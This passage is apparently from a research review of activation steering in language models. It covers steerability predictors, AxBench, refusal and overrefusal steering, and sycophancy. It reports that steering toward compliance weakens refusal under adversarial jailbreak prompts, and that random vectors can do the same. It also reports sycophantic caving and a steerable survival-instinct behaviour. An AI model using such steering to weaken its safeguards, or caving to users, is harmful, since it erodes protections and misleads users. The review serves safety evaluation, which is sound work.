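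The experiments applied the same multiplier to every behaviour without rescaling the vectors, so behaviours with high agreement, which had longer vectors, received a larger push. Vector length may therefore explain part of the prediction. It is less likely to explain the reversals, because a larger push in the same direction would mostly enlarge a shift without changing its sign.

Raising agreement did not improve steering. Braun built vectors from seven prompt formats, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. When the prompts included instructions but no answer, agreement was so high that ten pairs usually gave almost the same vector as 500. These vectors steered no better on average, and in every format steering moved the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. One likely reason is that every pair contained the same two instructions, so the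 differences within pairs would agree even if the model's representation of the behaviour varied from question to question. A developer can't rely on agreement without checking what the pairs have in common.

Measured separation also depends on the direction researchers choose. When Braun used directions chosen by trained classifiers, even the least steerable behaviours separated almost completely. This is unsurprising, because a classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, however they are labelled.

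The link between separation and steerability also holds in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. The correlation was 0.76 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. Removing either the differences between datasets or those between layers lowered the overall correlation only to 0.74.

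To find out why the ratio works, they generated artificial activations with a known true direction for the target feature. The ratio correlated strongly with how well CAA recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but not with how much the features overlapped. Low separation may therefore mean that the vector points in the wrong direction. But the simulation assumes that the target has one true direction, which nobody has established for sycophancy or honesty.

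### Fifty behaviours in free text

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached the opposite conclusion about prediction. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 targets, including personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and impressions of public figures. GPT-4.1 rated the written answers from 0 to 100. The size of the difference between positive and negative examples explained almost none of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.002). With 50 targets, they would almost certainly have detected a correlation as strong as 0.76.

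The two sets of results can both be right, because they concern different quantities. Bas and Novak used the size of a difference without dividing it by the spread, so their measure would rank the heavily overlapping groups in the example above ahead of the well-separated ones. They describe the measure once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between trait ratings, and it is unclear which they used.

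The studies also measured different outcomes. The multiple-choice studies measured how far steering moved the model, whereas Bas and Novak measured how strongly the trait appeared in the steered text. On their measure, a model that is agreeable by default would score well on agreeableness even if the vector did nothing. Their study therefore does not refute d′ as a predictor, but it shows that a developer cannot use the size of the difference as a shortcut. It also leaves open whether d′ predicts which behaviours are steerable in free text.

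The type of target mattered more. The table gives the average trait rating for steering and for a prompt that told the same model to adopt the persona.

| Type of target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. A prompt brings out the model's knowledge about Curie, so the model must already have that knowledge and the vector fails to retrieve it. It is less certain that steering works better for dispositions than for archetypes. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, archetypes reached higher peak ratings than personality traits or misaligned behaviours. Public figures did worst in both analyses.

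The trait ratings also don't measure the damage to the text. Across all targets, steering reduced average relevance to 44.0 and average coherence to 49.3, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. Bas and Novak report that steering raised hallucination scores more than 60 points above those for prompting, and they warn that attackers could exploit this. Because coherence was so low, some of that increase may come from incoherent text that the judge mistook for hallucination, an error Hundia and colleagues warn about.

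### Recognising a concept and steering towards it

Steering can fail even when concepts are clearly separated. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that a trained classifier could recognise concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

Billa's own predictor uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer. The score is the share of prompts for which this already gives the right next word. Across 24 pairs of simple concepts and five models, a pair's highest score at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Naming a continent scored high and steered well, while telling odd from even numbers scored near zero and hardly steered.

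Those correlations partly reflect concepts that scored zero and could not be steered. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones. All 24 pairs also used matched templates. When Billa compared more varied tasks, such as arithmetic, geography and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. A developer choosing between refusal, sycophancy and honesty would also have to compare varied tasks, which is harder. The method also needs a single correct next word, so it cannot assess sycophancy or hallucination, as Hundia and colleagues point out.

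Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared recognition with steering on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, AxBench, uses lists of 500 concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a method learns from 144 synthetic examples and then steers the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A judge scores how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

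S = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so repeating the concept in unreadable text earns no points. Wu and colleagues use five instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and five others to test it.

The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer. Recognition is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

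| Method | Recognition | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder (features learned without labels) | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detected concepts nearly as well as the best method, but it steered worse than the sparse autoencoder, which detected them poorly. Prompting steered best on average, and every form of fine-tuning tested also beat the steering vectors. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting in the smaller model, where it scored 0.633 at the earlier layer against 0.698 for prompting, but it was well behind in the larger model.

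With every steering method, instruction-following fell steadily as strength increased. The concept score mostly kept rising at the later layers, but rose and then fell at the earlier ones. Bas and Novak found a similar pattern, in which trait ratings peaked at moderate strengths while relevance and coherence kept falling.

The low score for the difference of averages may partly reflect the training data. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, and the Gemma model being steered wrote the others, in response to different instructions. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore captures differences in author and topic as well as the concept. Hundia and colleagues tried a construction that they attribute to AxBench for behaviours such as sycophancy and found that it suited those behaviours poorly.

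Where researchers record the activations also affects how well steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built vectors in three models for 20 targets, including everyday concepts, writing styles, refusal and nonsense. They counted an answer as a success only if it showed the target and stayed readable. Vectors recorded at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model answered, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour, without the prompt, succeeded 19.8% of the time. Averaging over the prompt and answer together gave 42.6%, although in Qwen this did slightly better than using the last prompt token.

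These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so they probably overstate what a developer would get on new questions. The gap between them still matters for surveys, because a behaviour that looks unsteerable may only need a vector from a different position. CAA records activations at the answer letter, when the choice is already in the text. Ye and colleagues argue that the state just before a behaviour begins is usually more useful, which may be another reason refusal vectors from lettered answers rarely increase written refusal.

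### Adding a concept and controlling a behaviour

AxBench gives a model credit for mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a question about something else. This reasonably tests whether a method can add unrelated content while keeping the answer useful. The task resembles giving an assistant a constant style or persona, but it differs from safety behaviours in several ways.

Whether a safety behaviour is appropriate usually depends on the request. An assistant should refuse to explain how to make a weapon but answer a question about cooking, so a vector that produced refusals everywhere would be a failure. On AxBench, by contrast, steering succeeds when the concept appears in every answer. Refusal also conflicts with AxBench's instruction score, because declining a request means not carrying it out. Steering for honesty may have no content to add, because a lie needs no special vocabulary.

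The concepts are also narrow. Wu and colleagues took them from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words rather than abstract ideas. Success on these concepts is therefore weak evidence that steering works on sycophancy. The loss of relevance at high steering strengths is more likely to carry over, because it appeared across hundreds of concepts and again in the 50-behaviour study.

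Prompting's lead in AxBench gives developers good reason to include a prompt in any comparison, but it does not show that prompting would also outperform other methods when a user is hostile. Telling a model to mention a bridge is easy, and nobody in the benchmark tries to make it stop. A safety instruction has to hold even when a user argues against it or tries to trick the model into ignoring it.

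### Using separation to choose a layer

Separation may help a developer steer a chosen behaviour even if it cannot identify which behaviours are steerable in free text. Hundia and colleagues ranked 22 layers by d′ for five behaviours in three models and compared the highest-ranked layers with the best layer from a full search. The full search took 110 steered runs per behaviour, while testing only the top-ranked layer took five and testing the top three took 15. The table gives the median share of the best achievable improvement that each approach reached.

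| Activations used to build the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

This is good evidence that the method carries over from multiple choice to free text, as long as the vector does not come from the answer's last token. But the medians hide some poor choices of layer. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors built just before the answer, the top-ranked layer scored 0.44 while another scored 0.97. The comparison also did not include a fixed rule, such as always steering at the middle layer, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from d′.

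The developer still has to choose a steering strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to predict, from activations early in an answer, whether steering will succeed or will fail in one of two ways. This could shorten the search for a strength, but the classifier can't make a prediction until the model has started writing under steering, so it doesn't help the developer choose which behaviours to steer beforehand.

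Measuring separation on lettered answers could mislead a developer making that choice. In the multiple-choice data of Hundia and colleagues, sycophancy and survival instinct (a wish to avoid being shut down) had the lowest separation, with a maximum d′ of about 1.7 to 2.5, compared with 5 to 10 for the other three behaviours. A developer screening on those figures would have dropped both. With new vectors built from free text just before the answer, steering at the best layer raised the survival instinct score from between 0.07 and 0.41 without steering to at least 0.99 out of 1 in all three models. Sycophancy also rose sharply.

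## Refusal: side effects, coherence and robustness

Of the safety behaviours, refusal seems the one that methods developed on toy tasks are most likely to work on. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations has a large effect on whether the model refuses. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered models on refusal, hallucination and bias, and refusal changed the most.

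A developer needs a steering vector to be selective as well as strong, because some harmless requests sound much like harmful ones. A vector that makes every refusal less likely would help a user who asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, but it would also help one who asks how to make a bomb.

The evidence that refusal is easy to steer also covers only one direction, towards compliance. Siu and colleagues tested the robustness of models' safeguards by measuring how far steering makes them comply with harmful requests. They left out steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything, and because their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Their result shows that steering can weaken a safeguard, but it is little evidence that steering can make a safeguard better at distinguishing harmful requests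 from harmless ones.

### Three kinds of specificity

Safety-trained models often decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault known as overrefusal. Steering might correct this without retraining, provided the model still refuses harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* and divided specificity into three kinds.

General specificity means that steering leaves fluency and unrelated abilities intact. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives when the inputs change, for example to adversarial prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Many steering studies test whether the intended effect holds on new inputs, but that does not show whether side effects appear on them. Of the 12 earlier methods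 and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight checked general specificity in some way, two checked control specificity, and none checked robust specificity.

They compared five methods. Two used the difference of averages or the weights of a linear probe as the vector. Two others trained the vector, one to make compliant answers more likely and the other with ReFT-r1, the method that came closest to prompting in AxBench. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, starts from the direction that separates needlessly refused requests from ordinary ones and removes whatever it shares with the direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. The remaining direction should affect only the needless refusals.

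The other four methods had no such protection built in, so Goyal and Daumé added it through the data. Their examples of desired behaviour included both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. They also chose the steering strength that gave the widest gap between compliance with benign and harmful requests on 100 validation examples. They did not use adversarial prompts to build or tune the vectors.

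Goyal and Daumé tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They counted an answer to a benign request as compliant if it contained no refusal phrase such as "I am sorry, I can not". For harmful requests, they used another model, Llama Guard 2, to rate how harmful the answers were, and defined the safety score as one minus that rating. The robustness test combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 adversarial prompts, giving 2,500 test cases.

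### Safe on plain requests, less safe on adversarial ones

Steering Llama 3.1 8B with the difference of averages raised its compliance with benign requests from 0.84 to 0.92. On a second, harder set of benign requests that were not used to build the vector, compliance rose from 0.43 to 0.58. Safety on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.93, which was not statistically significant, but under adversarial prompts it fell from 0.55 to 0.27. A developer who had run only the first three tests would have missed this larger drop and probably put the vector into use.

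The same pattern appeared with every method. The table gives each model's unsteered score, then the average change across the five methods.

| Model | Compliance, benign requests | Safety, plainly harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84, +0.07 | 0.97, −0.04 | 0.55, −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84, +0.08 | 0.88, 0.00 | 0.60, −0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68, +0.27 | 0.95, −0.05 | 0.92, −0.10 |
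| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63, +0.13 | 0.92, +0.04 | 0.60, −0.14 |

Safety under adversarial prompts fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé describe the losses in Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55%, but these percentages are relative to its starting score of 0.55. On plainly harmful requests, safety fell by an average of about 0.01 across the 20 combinations.

The contrast is partly due to different starting scores. When a model is almost always safe, a moderate push towards compliance barely changes its score, while the same push near the middle of the scale changes many answers. In the Llama example, the odds of a safe answer fell by a factor of 2.4 on plainly harmful requests (from about 32 to 1 to about 13 to 1) and by a factor of 3.3 under adversarial prompts. The vector may therefore have weakened refusal by similar amounts in both tests, even though the score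 fell much less in the test where it started high. Starting scores can't explain the whole contrast, because in Gemma all five methods slightly raised safety on plainly harmful requests but lowered it under adversarial prompts.

Within each model, the methods that reduced needless refusals most also tended to lose the most robustness. In Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe had the largest gain in compliance (0.10) and the largest loss of safety under adversarial prompts (0.30), while the vector trained on compliant answers had the smallest gain (0.04) and the smallest loss (0.19). This may be because some methods steer more strongly than others. The trade-off differed a lot between models, though. Llama 3.2 3B gained the most compliance on average and lost the least safety, perhaps because it resisted adversarial prompts much better before steering.

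Vectors built with and without training examples that protect refusal gave similar results. Partial orthogonalization did somewhat better. Averaged over the four models, it raised safety on plain requests by about 0.02 and lowered it under adversarial prompts by 0.14, compared with a drop of 0.19 for the difference of averages. However, it raised compliance by 0.13, less than the 0.17 gain from the difference of averages.

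Safety scores need a check on the text itself, as one result in Qwen shows. The vector trained on compliant answers raised safety on plain requests by 0.05 and lost only 0.05 under adversarial prompts, the smallest loss in the study. But it also cut the model's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33 and its fluency score from −3.78 to about −16. Without the MMLU and fluency tests, this might have looked like the most robust method. Broken text can count as compliant because it contains no refusal phrase, and as safe because it contains no usable instructions.

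Those general tests could miss a loss of ability. The Llama vector in the example lowered MMLU from 0.55 to 0.48, which Goyal and Daumé class as not significant, but a test of 500 questions can't rule out a real loss of that size. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K even without steering, mostly because it didn't follow the required answer format, so steering couldn't lower its score. More lenient marking also showed little difference, however.

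### Why the margin matters

To explain the loss, Goyal and Daumé plotted the two main directions of variation in the activations for four kinds of request. Plainly harmful requests were separate from harmless ones, but adding an adversarial prompt moved harmful requests much closer to the harmless region. Vectors trained to increase compliance in that region therefore also increased it for the harmful requests that had moved there.

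For methods that add a fixed vector, the explanation can be even simpler, because the vector shifts the activation by the same amount for every prompt. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation is above 0 on some scale, a plainly harmful request sits at 5, and an adversarial version of it sits at 1. A shift of −2 moves them to 3 and −1, so the model still refuses the plain request but complies with the adversarial one. A test using only plain requests would show no change in behaviour, even though the margin by which the model refuses them had shrunk by two fifths.

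Both accounts are plausible, but a plot of two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions is weak evidence for either. The study also doesn't compare steering with a prompt or fine-tuning that reduces needless refusals by the same amount. If the margin account is right, those methods might reduce robustness too, because the problem would come from making a model more compliant by any means. A developer choosing between steering and retraining would need that comparison.

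Goyal and Daumé suggest tuning the vector or its strength on adversarial prompts, but warn that this may not protect against new ones. They studied one task, in models of up to eight billion parameters. Within that range the evidence is strong, because the loss appeared in every model and with every method. Harmlessness did not carry over, but the vectors mostly kept reducing needless refusals on the second set of benign requests, which a developer could easily have taken as a sign of robustness.

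### Damage to other safety behaviours

Refusal of harmful requests is the behaviour most closely related to needless refusal, so it is the obvious one to check. Siu and colleagues checked more widely, using 18 datasets that cover nine safety-related areas. They steered five of these areas and measured all nine each time.

| Area | What the tests measure | Steered? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Compliance with harmful requests | Yes, to reduce refusal |
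| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about groups | Yes |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers | Yes |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Contradicting the supplied text | Yes |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Inventing facts | Yes |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand bias, posing as human, prolonging conversations | No |
| Reasoning | Science and expert-level questions | No |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, distorting a user's opinion when rephrasing it | No |
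| Normative judgement | Everyday morality, political views | In a side experiment |

The main models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three of the five methods used average differences. CAA adds a direction, and the other two remove or reset one. The last two methods used the main direction of variation in the activations or in differences between them. For each method, Siu and colleagues searched over layers and, where it applied, strengths. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount.

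Under these settings, two of the five methods produced nearly all of the effect on refusal, achieving more than half of the possible change in most models. CAA barely changed refusal, and in earlier studies it had barely raised refusal in written answers. Its weak effect here may be partly due to its contrast pairs, which used questions about whether an instruction was harmful, with "Yes" and "No" as the lettered options. The vector may therefore have captured how the model classifies a request more than whether it declines one.

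Siu and colleagues summarise side effects in a number they call entanglement. For n datasets outside the steered area, with scores that change by d₁ to dₙ, it is:

E = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n)

If one score falls by 12 points and another rises by 5, E is about 9.2. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes more weight. Because squaring also makes E count improvements as side effects, the team separately calculated the share of E² that came from harmful changes. In this example, that share is 144/169, or 85%.

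The table gives E in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harmful.

| Area affected | Steering refusal | Steering hallucination | Steering bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
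| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Reducing refusal had the largest side effects, and on social behaviours 99% of E² came from harmful changes. Sycophancy and the tendency to prolong conversations worsened most consistently. These averages probably understate the damage from a method that does reduce refusal, because they include three methods that hardly changed it. The largest single loss on a social behaviour was 76%, and reducing refusal lowered scores on everyday morality by up to 26%. Of the side effects the team could classify, 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. The harmful ones tended to be larger and made up 84.3% of the squared total.

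The link between refusal and sycophancy may come partly from similarities between the tests. A model passes many of the social tests by refusing to do something, such as endorse a user's dubious claim or pose as a human friend. Steering that makes a model less willing to refuse harmful requests could make it less willing to refuse these as well. That would still matter to users, but the tests would partly be measuring the same change several times.

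The scores for social behaviours are also less reliable than the others. Each is based on about 110 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. In earlier work, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters was moderate to good (average kappa 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Siu and colleagues advise reading these scores as trends.

Other side effects changed direction between models. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by 28% to the left in one case and by 25% to the right in another. Llama failed to give a valid option so often that the team compared the probabilities of the answer letters instead, so these shifts reflect preferences between letters more than what the models would write. Reducing refusal made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements but had a negligible effect in Qwen. In the side experiment, steering Llama towards better moral judgement with two of the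 methods also increased both kinds of bias. A developer therefore cannot assume that improving one safety behaviour will improve related ones, or that a vector harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

The table's low figures for refusal also hide individual failures. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to contradict its source text less often, one configuration made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, more biased and less moral. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that vectors for harmless concepts, and even random vectors, can weaken refusal. A developer who steers only for tone or topic therefore has reason to test refusal too.

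### What a toy task leaves out

Steering hardly affected reasoning, with an entanglement below 2 points in every case. Most earlier studies tested general ability to show that steering did little harm, but this result suggests that damage was unlikely to appear there. The reasoning tests were multiple-choice and allowed the model only one token, so they would miss the kind of loss that Raj found when models had to write out their working on GSM8K.

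Toy tasks have a more basic gap, because they contain no related behaviour for steering to damage. The antonym task includes no similar-looking words that the model should leave unanswered, and the quaternion puzzle has no neighbouring skill that the model must keep while its state changes. A perfect score on either task therefore gives no information about control specificity. It also gives none about robust specificity, because nobody is rewording the prompts to make the model fail.

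Toy networks with several attributes come closer to testing for side effects, since an experimenter can steer colour and check whether shape has changed. But features did not overlap in the networks that Krasheninnikov and Krueger used, and Siu and colleagues suggest that overlap caused the side effects they found. They stress that their experiments don't test this hypothesis. Even a toy network with overlapping features would have only the relationships its designers put in. A language model learns from its training data which behaviours go together, and few people would have predicted that reducing hallucination would change the political views it expresses.

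### Keeping free text coherent

Siu and colleagues stopped every written answer after 64 tokens, which is long enough to detect a refusal but too short to see whether an answer becomes incoherent. Their models also answered only a single message, whereas an assistant may have to stay coherent through a long conversation. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, both much larger than the models in the refusal studies. They gave each model malicious instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion.

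Their main idea is to leave an activation alone when it already looks right. They trained a classifier on 50 contrasting examples per trait, which gives a direction and a boundary along it. A fixed vector pushes every token's activation by the same amount. Their target method moves only activations below the boundary and sends them all to one chosen value. Their mirror method also moves only activations below the boundary, but by a distance proportional to how far below it they are. If m is the boundary, p is the activation's position along the direction and α is the strength, the mirror method's rule is:

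p′ = p + 2α(m − p) when p < m, and p′ = p otherwise

Suppose the boundary is 2, the fixed push is 3, the target value is 5 and the mirror method has α = 1.

| Starting position | Fixed vector | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Only the fixed vector moves the activation that started at 3, which needed no correction.

The next table gives results for Llama. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. MMLU accuracy was 82.2% without steering.

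| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, unsteered | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious instructions, unsteered | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

All three methods restored much of the trait, and the mirror method did the least damage to general knowledge. It also restored the trait least, recovering 38 of the 69 lost points of honesty, compared with 53 for the target method. It may therefore do less damage partly because it steers less.

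In single answers, the selective methods were clearly more coherent than the fixed vector only for compassion. For honesty, all three methods had coherence scores between 87 and 89. The team had chosen layers and strengths that kept at least 90% of normal coherence where possible, which partly explains the similar scores. In Qwen, the fixed vector restored more honesty than the mirror method (80 against 54), and both had a coherence score of 93.

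The methods differed more in longer conversations. In one test, a second copy of the model played a distressed person seeking support over ten turns. Every method sustained compassion, but coherence declined with the fixed vector and stayed level with the other two. By the ninth turn, about 18% of the four-word sequences within an answer were repeats under the fixed vector, up from 4% at the start. Only the mirror method kept this figure stable. At higher strengths, the fixed vector also lengthened single answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

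In a five-turn test of honesty, answers stayed coherent under all three methods, but those steered with the fixed vector again reused the most text from earlier turns. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation grows, and compared with them, the mirror method added little or no repetition. A coherence score for one answer would not have shown most of this difference, so multi-turn tests are worth the extra effort for any behaviour that a developer plans to steer throughout a conversation.

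Selective steering can go wrong by correcting text that isn't dishonest. Llama lost 16 points on MMLU under the target method because its activations on ordinary questions often fell below the honesty boundary. The mirror method also corrected these activations, but most were presumably close to the boundary, where its corrections are small. In Qwen, the target method preserved general abilities under honesty steering, so a boundary that works in one model can be badly placed in another.

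Siu and colleagues ran into a similar problem with conditional steering, which applies a vector only when the prompt resembles those it is meant for. This changed refusal as much as unrestricted steering did, with side effects close to those of the more cautious standard settings. It worked poorly for bias because the test prompts looked too much like ordinary instructions, so the vector was also applied to prompts it wasn't meant for.

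Refusal could be a harder case for both approaches. They use an activation's position to decide when to steer, and the plots by Goyal and Daumé suggest that adversarial prompts change that position. If an adversarial prompt moved a harmful request into the harmless region, a vector meant to reduce needless refusals only on requests that look harmless might switch on, and one meant to strengthen refusal only on requests that look harmful might stay off. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering on plainly harmful requests, and Herbster and colleagues leave refusal to future work.

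## Sycophancy: reducing false agreement without reducing all agreement

Steering against sycophancy can make a model stop agreeing with users who are right, just as steering against needless refusal can weaken the refusals it should keep. Gao et al. and Raj found that sycophancy vectors change written answers, but less agreement is an improvement only where the agreement was unwarranted.

Sycophancy takes several forms. A model may give up a correct answer because the user doubts it (called caving or capitulation), endorse an opinion because the user holds it, or praise the user excessively. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of agreement that can look identical: sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim although it knows the right answer, and genuine agreement, in which it repeats a true one. For example,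 replying "5" to a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic, whereas replying "6" to a user who says it is 6 is genuine agreement.

### Same sycophancy score, different accuracy

A test that contains only false claims can't show whether a vector targets sycophancy or makes the model disagree with everyone. Suppose users make 100 correct claims and 100 incorrect ones, and two vectors each cut agreement with the incorrect claims from 60 to 20. Their results on the incorrect claims would be identical even if one vector also reduced agreement with the correct claims.

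| | Agrees with correct claims | Agrees with incorrect claims | Right responses out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 95 | 60 | 135 |
| Vector A | 90 | 20 | 170 |
| Vector B | 50 | 20 | 130 |

The vectors work equally well on incorrect claims, but vector B also makes the model contradict half of the users who are right, which leaves it slightly less accurate than it was without steering.

Whether steering raises accuracy also depends on how often users are right. Vector A gains 40 right responses per 100 incorrect claims and loses 5 per 100 correct ones, so it raises accuracy only if fewer than 89% of claims are correct (40/45). For vector B the limit is 47% (40/85). If nearly everything users say is true, even a fairly selective vector could lower accuracy.

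### Asking from both sides

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this problem by having the user take each side of a topic in separate conversations. For example, the user thinks the Earth is flat in one conversation and round in the other. Buchan prompts the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, say YES or NO, and explain its answer. The 25 topics are made up of 13 matters of opinion, six common misconceptions and six settled facts.

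Asking a model whether it agrees with each side of a comparison helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it probably has a stable preference for books. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics met this threshold, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, with average agreement of 93%.

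The steering vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed, at layer 8. At the highest steering strength that left the text coherent, agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell to about 9%. Agreement with the six correct facts also fell by about a fifth, to 72%, so the model confirmed less often that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. Before steering, it almost never agreed with the false versions of these facts, so a test using only those would have shown no side effect.

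However, the vector did not suppress all agreement equally. Agreement with five of the six facts started at an average of 96%, close to the rate for the sycophantic topics, and fell by only 14%. Buchan could also predict which topics would change most from the lower of the model's two agreement rates, which correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones.

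The prompt mattered even more than the vector. The model agreed with both sides of three taste questions 93% of the time when told to act as a friend, but only 5% of the time without that instruction. Without it, steering had almost no false agreement left to remove, yet half the earlier dose lowered agreement with three correct facts from 100% to 70%. With the friend instruction, the same dose lowered it only to 97%. Each figure for facts comes from about 30 answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

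Some loss of warranted agreement was predictable, because Buchan built the vector by contrasting all kinds of agreement with disagreement. The experiment also mostly compares matters of taste with matters of fact. Because the model rarely accepted false facts, the experiment can't show how much the vector would improve accuracy on claims where the model defers to a mistaken user. In Mistral 7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

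Buchan found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied clearly different subspaces, although the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. This separation suggests that a more selective vector might exist. But the subspaces may partly reflect subject matter, because the sycophantic topics were mostly pets, drinks and seasons, while the facts were about science and history.

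### When the user is right to object

A user's objection is useful when the model's first answer was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often a model abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones when challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Qwen3 4B, steering reduced the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy after the challenge did not change, because the steered model kept nearly all its answers, whether right or wrong.

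A developer could steer only when the model's first answer is likely to be right. Lee tried this, using classifiers to estimate whether the first answer was correct. In Qwen3 4B, this raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points if the experimenter already knew which answers were right.

These steering tests were seriously limited because Lee read the model's final answer immediately after the challenge, without letting it reason. Reply length makes a large difference even without steering. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers after the challenge and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The trade-off under steering may therefore be milder when the model can write a full reply.

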